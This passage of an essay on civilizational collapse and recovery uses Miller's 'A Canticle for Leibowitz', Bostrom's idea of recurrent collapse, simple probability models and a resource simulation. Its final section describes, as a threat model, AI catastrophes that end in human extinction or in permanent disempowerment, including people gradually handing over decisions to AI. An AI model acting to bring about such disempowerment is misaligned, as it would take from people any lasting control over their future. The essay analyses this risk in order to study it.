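A fuel shortage might prevent a society from industrializing again, rather than just delay it. Before industry, extra food mostly led to extra people, so living standards hardly rose until output grew faster than population. If energy is much harder to obtain the second time, a society might have mills, electric light and some good steel yet never grow that fast. This is the most serious version of the fuel argument, and Dartnell's substitutes do not resolve it. Surface coal would resolve it for societies that had it, so MacAskill's advice is sensible even for people who expect recovery.

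### A population that stays small

Two essays in the anthology *Essays on Longtermism* give reasons to doubt that the population would grow back after a collapse, as recovery estimates usually assume. In "Depopulation and Longtermism", Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that the rapid growth of recent centuries need not continue or return, and that technological progress depends on population size. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden's essay, "Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models", concerns permanent population losses. For example, if a population grows at a fixed rate, a disaster that kills half the people leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been.

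Small populations can also lose what they know. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compares learning to photocopying, in which most copies are worse than the original. In a large population, a few pupils will outdo their teachers and make up for the rest, but a small population may have no such pupils. People in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave.

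One reply is that low birth rates would not last, because groups with more children would make up more of each new generation. This reply is strong for the early centuries, when survivors would also lack the contraception, long schooling and city life that go with small families today. Low birth rates seem more likely to become a problem later, because a half-rebuilt society could have clinics and schools, and small families with them, before it had enough people to support the specialists that advanced industry needs.

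### What counts as recovery

People who disagree about recovery often mean different things by the word. If recovery means a return to farming states, like those in the novel in 3174, it is close to certain as long as people survive and the climate stays stable. The main exceptions are strange ones, such as a plant disease that wipes out the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize.

Recovery to the technology of 1945, with heavy industry and nuclear weapons, is still likely, but coal and population matter most for this target. Rodriguez's draft switches between industrial society and today's technology as its target, although Britain took about two centuries to get from one to the other. The danger of nuclear attack might return before heavy industry does, if someone gets hold of warheads that survived the collapse.

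Rebuilding a civilization able to settle space would be much harder. Zach Weinersmith, who has written a book on space settlement, told 80,000 Hours that a Mars colony would probably need about a million people to survive the loss of Earth, and perhaps far more. The lowest figure he had found was 100,000, and it assumed great advances in robotics. Survivors of a collapse would need an economy large enough to send that many people. The history of farming and of British coal doesn't show how likely that is, because nobody has ever done it. Miller assumes that his superpowers have managed it and have colonies around other stars.

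An unrecovered collapse, one after which civilization never regains its former capacities, can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody starves after the first few years. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than the death of 99% of humanity, since it would also prevent all future generations. That comparison depends on the remaining 1% eventually rebuilding. If Miller's world had permanently stopped developing in 3174, when it had city-states and one electric lamp, it would have been an unrecovered collapse even if people had lived in it for hundreds of thousands of years.

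## Whether a rebuilt civilization would destroy itself again

Miller's third claim is that a rebuilt civilization would destroy itself again. Nature works the same way after a collapse as before it, so people who recover science will eventually recover nuclear weapons too. Recovery doesn't make people less proud or states less competitive, so given enough time somebody will use the weapons. The last abbot, Zerchi, asks God whether people must always "play the Phoenix in an unending sequence of rise and fall."

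Few people would dispute the point about physics. The claim that nothing else changes is doubtful, and Miller argues for it mainly through a quarrel in 3174 over who pays scholars.

### Taddeo and Paulo

Thon Taddeo's academy, the collegium, depends on Hannegan's support. Taddeo dislikes some of what Hannegan does, but tells Dom Paulo that he "can't fight the prince who makes my work possible." He argues that the collegium may benefit if Hannegan conquers more land, and that mankind will benefit if the collegium does well. Paulo asks who will control the new power over nature, what they will use it for and how anyone will restrain them. He says the scholars can still decide these things, but others will decide for them if they put it off. He tells Taddeo to choose whether to serve God or Hannegan first. Taddeo asks scornfully whether he should work for the Church instead.

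Taddeo faces a difficult choice. Shmoop's study guide *Abbot Dom Paulo* describes it as a choice between supporting the collegium and murdering it, and Hannegan would keep his army either way. Paulo can speak freely because the monks live on the edge of Hannegan's political system. But Taddeo's defence would justify serving any ruler, since a larger state can always pay for more research. Paulo never explains how scholars could control a discovery once other people understood it.

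Before he leaves, Taddeo gives Paulo some sketches of its fortifications that would have helped Hannegan turn the abbey into a military base. The two men shake hands, which Paulo takes as a sign of "mutual respect between foes." Taddeo evidently had more freedom to refuse his patron than he had claimed, at least in small things.

### The war of 3781

By Zerchi's time, people have had nuclear weapons again for nearly two centuries and have used them only twice, on a small scale. Zerchi tells his monks that rulers now know what nuclear war does, because children still inherit genetic damage from the Flame Deluge, and that only madmen would repeat it.

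An underground nuclear explosion destroys Itu Wan, a city in the Asian Coalition, and rumours differ over whether it was an accident. The Atlantic Confederacy fires a warning shot over the South Pacific and later attacks the Coalition's space platforms. The Coalition destroys Texarkana, killing millions. The World Court arranges a ten-day ceasefire, after which the war resumes.

Even without pride, two armed states that distrust each other and an explosion that neither can explain to the other's satisfaction would be enough for a rebuilt civilization to destroy itself again. Two centuries without nuclear war are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one war in 200 years is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Lasting safety would require the yearly risk to keep falling, and Miller gives no sign that it does.

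Rick Searle, who writes the blog Utopia or Dystopia, cites the novel as an example of technology advancing while morality does not. He acknowledges that Miller's fears have not come true so far, although the Cuban Missile Crisis came close three years after the novel appeared, and that the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people have become much less violent. The philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks neuroscience and drugs might improve people morally. Searle doubts that this would prevent wars, because a group could use the same techniques to bind its members more tightly against outsiders. A world that could improve everyone without this happening would already have solved the problem of rivalry.

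Searle thinks most of the danger comes from groups that each rationally pursue their own good. This explanation fits the war of 3781 better than a general flaw in human nature does, and it leaves more room for treaties and inspections to help. Mind Matters' *A Canticle for Leibowitz, a Canticle of Speculative Warning* (2024) blames a permanent human tendency to self-destruction but still calls the novel a story of hope.

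### The monks and the ship

The monks preserved the science that made the second war possible, and some of them have misgivings about its spread. Brians asks students why these monks are uneasy after so many centuries of preserving it. In Searle's reading, the Poet, a guest at the abbey, goes further and condemns both the monks and the collegium for allying knowledge with military power.

The monks seem to have done little to cause the war. Taddeo had worked out how electricity moves without seeing their books, and the last war came six centuries after the abbey built its lamp. If the Memorabilia saved scientists a hundred years, both nuclear weapons and better medicine probably arrived about that much sooner.

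Paulo could perhaps have set conditions. He refuses to let Taddeo take the Memorabilia to Texarkana but lets anyone study them at the abbey, which at least stops any one ruler from owning them. Keeping them secret would have been riskier. Taddeo warns him that if he saves wisdom until the world is wise, the world will never have it. Withholding only the dangerous parts has the same problems as editing any archive.

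Human survival away from Earth does not depend on the ship that leaves as the bombs fall, because colonies around other stars already exist. The ship's mission is to continue the Church there. If the colonies can support themselves, a war on Earth cannot kill everyone, and the distances between stars would make it hard for one war to reach them all. But the colonists have the same science as people on Earth, and presumably the same rivalries. Searle sees the seeds of a new civilization in the ship, but probably not "the beginning of an eternal spring."

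### Recurrent collapse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls Miller's pattern "recurrent collapse," which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines as a never-ending cycle of collapse followed by recovery. He counts it as a form of permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could achieve. He therefore considers it an existential catastrophe, even though each collapse is temporary.

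Bostrom thinks a repeating cycle of collapse and recovery needs an unusual cause. It must be strong enough to bring down civilization everywhere, but too weak to kill everyone. It must also recur whenever civilization reaches a certain level, despite chance differences and people's attempts to learn from earlier failures. In the novel, nuclear war meets the first two requirements, since it ruins the whole world and leaves survivors. Miller offers much less support for the third, because he shows only one recovery and one repetition.

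A rebuilt civilization might reinvent some other destructive technology more reliably than the atomic bomb. Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that is easy to make, does enormous harm and allows no effective defence. The atomic bomb might have been one if weapons-grade uranium or plutonium were not rare and expensive to produce. Even an unusually peaceful civilization would be in trouble if it drew a black ball, because somebody in a large population would use it.

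The astronomer Milan Ćirković discusses Bostrom's later version of this idea, the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that technological development under present conditions will make the devastation of civilization likely. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes a map of possible technologies that would show the dangerous ones in advance. Survivors with a good archive would already have part of such a map, up to the date of the collapse, which would give them an advantage over the first civilization if they could read the archive and believed it.

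Bostrom's argument about recurrent collapse does not rely on Miller's novel. Ye Wenjie, named in Ćirković's title, is a character from another novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*.

### The odds over several eras

Bostrom also argues that the longer a cycle runs, the more likely something is to break it. Suppose, for illustration, that each technological era ends in lasting safety with probability 0.3, extinction with probability 0.1 and collapse with probability 0.6. If every collapse leads to recovery and the odds stay the same, the chance *P* of eventually reaching safety satisfies *P* = 0.3 + 0.6*P*, so *P* = 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The chance that the cycle is still going after ten eras is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The cycle could go on for ever only if safety and extinction both had zero probability.

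The 75% depends heavily on what happens after each collapse.

| Assumption about later eras | Chance of eventual safety |
|---|---|
| Every collapse leads to recovery, with the same odds each time | 75% |
| A fifth of collapses are permanent | 58% |
| Every collapse leads to recovery, but the chance of safety falls from 0.3 to 0.2, then 0.1, then zero | 46% |
| Every collapse leads to recovery, but there is an even chance that safety is impossible in every era | 43% |

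In the second case, the probability of another era is only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which gives 0.3/0.52. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on existential risk, starting with Parfit, for often assuming recovery.

The last case comes closest to Miller's question. It assumes that human nature either rules out lasting safety or gives each era a 0.6 chance of achieving it, with both equally likely. The first era's average chance of safety is still 0.3, but later attempts help only if safety is possible. A collapse would also be evidence that safety is impossible, raising the probability of that view from 50% to 75% if the chance of extinction stays at 0.1. People in Miller's 3781 know that civilization has failed once, so they have good reason to worry about their own.

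Another forum post, *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, divides the future into more states: extinction, a struggle for survival, preindustrial life, industrial life, a "time of perils" when people can wreck their own civilization, settlement of other planets, and settlement of other stars. The simplest of its three models keeps the odds the same after every collapse, like the first row of the table. The next lets them change, like the third row. The most detailed model follows the time of perils year by year, so it can include the effects of small setbacks. At a yearly collapse risk of 0.2%, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about two percentage points to the risk of collapse. If a collapse reduces the chance of long-term success by a fifth, the depression lowers that chance by about 0.4%.

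In these models, settling other stars counts as lasting safety. By that standard, Miller's superpowers may already be safe when they go to war, if their colonies can survive alone, and the second war would be terrible but confined to one planet. The post also explicitly leaves out how values might change after a catastrophe, which is Miller's main concern.

A related essay, *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, defines recovery as regaining technology up to the level at which a civilization could cause its own collapse, so recovery in this sense returns people to the danger without getting them past it. The essay's main concern is that each civilization uses the easiest resources and leaves its successors with worse odds. One commenter objects that this mostly makes recovery harder and has little bearing on what happens afterwards. The objection seems right if safety depends on agreements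 between states, but a shortage of resources could also matter after recovery if safety depends on building large settlements in space. Another commenter suggests that scarcity might make collapse less likely by forcing people to live more sustainably, though leftover nuclear weapons could have the opposite effect.

### A simulated cycle

In April 2026, Blanco and colleagues published a simulation of ten possible futures for civilization, with 200 runs of 1,000 years for each. Each future has a stock of resources, a yearly rate of use and a yearly chance of disaster. Technology grows by a fixed amount each year. When the stock runs out or disaster strikes, the civilization collapses, loses some of its technology and goes dormant, then restarts with a fraction of its original resources. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run.

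This result is less alarming than it sounds because Blanco and colleagues chose the values to fit the stories behind the futures, and they acknowledge that the values do not come from observation. In six of the seven futures, the starting stock of resources divided by yearly use comes to less than 700 years, so collapse within 1,000 years was practically built in. The seventh, Sword of Damocles, has enough for 1,600 years but faces a 0.5% chance of disaster every year, which gives it less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Two other futures that never collapse use no resources and face no disasters.

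The future closest to Miller's is Ouroboros, named after the snake that eats its own tail. Its civilization starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it first collapses around year 615. After 70 dormant years it gets back 35% of the original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years, until a second collapse around year 900. If the same equations ran beyond year 1,000, the civilization would keep collapsing about every 285 years, since nothing in them can end the cycle.

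Blanco and colleagues conclude that archives and recovery kits could help by increasing the fraction restored after a collapse. Their equations do not directly support this, because that fraction consists only of resources. Retained technology is a separate quantity, and it had a negligible effect on their results. This is unsurprising, since technology in the model does not save resources, find new ones or prevent disasters. A real library might help with all three, but the simulation does not show this.

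They make a better case for helping survivors understand an archive, which could shorten the dormant period. Halving that period in the Ouroboros case would keep civilization active for about 93% of the 1,000 years, up from about 86%. The second collapse would also come 35 years earlier, because people would start using up resources sooner.

The simulation does not test Miller's thesis that recovering science brings back the danger, because its yearly chance of disaster stays the same however much technology people have. In Ouroboros that chance is zero, so its civilization collapses only because it runs out of resources. A proper test would let the danger rise with technology and fall as people learned to cooperate, and the result would depend on which happened faster.

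### Catastrophes that end the cycle

Miller's cycle needs survivors who are free to rebuild, and an AI catastrophe might leave none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates recoverable AI disasters, however severe, from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In the last of these, people survive but lose any real influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it.

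If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to open an archive. Disempowered people might live in comfort and have every book ever written, yet be unable to change how their society works. This could happen without a disaster if people gradually handed over decisions until they could no longer take them back. A calculation based only on what happens after a collapse would leave out this possibility.

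In the earlier example, moving 0.1 of each era's probability from collapse to one of these permanent outcomes would cut the chance of eventual safety from 75% to 60%. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and they insist that serious damage is not evidence of permanent damage. Failure to recover by a given date also does not prove that recovery is impossible. An observer in Brother Francis's time, six centuries after the Flame Deluge, could easily have concluded that electric light was gone for good.

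AI could also pose a danger that returns with each recovery. A civilization might learn to control advanced AI, collapse in a nuclear war, and have to solve the problem again after losing most of what it had learned. Suppose the chance of permanently losing control is 10% in each era, and a civilization that avoids this has a 10% chance of later collapsing and rebuilding. The second attempt then adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9 percentage points, to the total risk. The added risk would be smaller if the difficulty depends mostly on the nature of AI, because one civilization's success would then be evidence that the next could succeed too.
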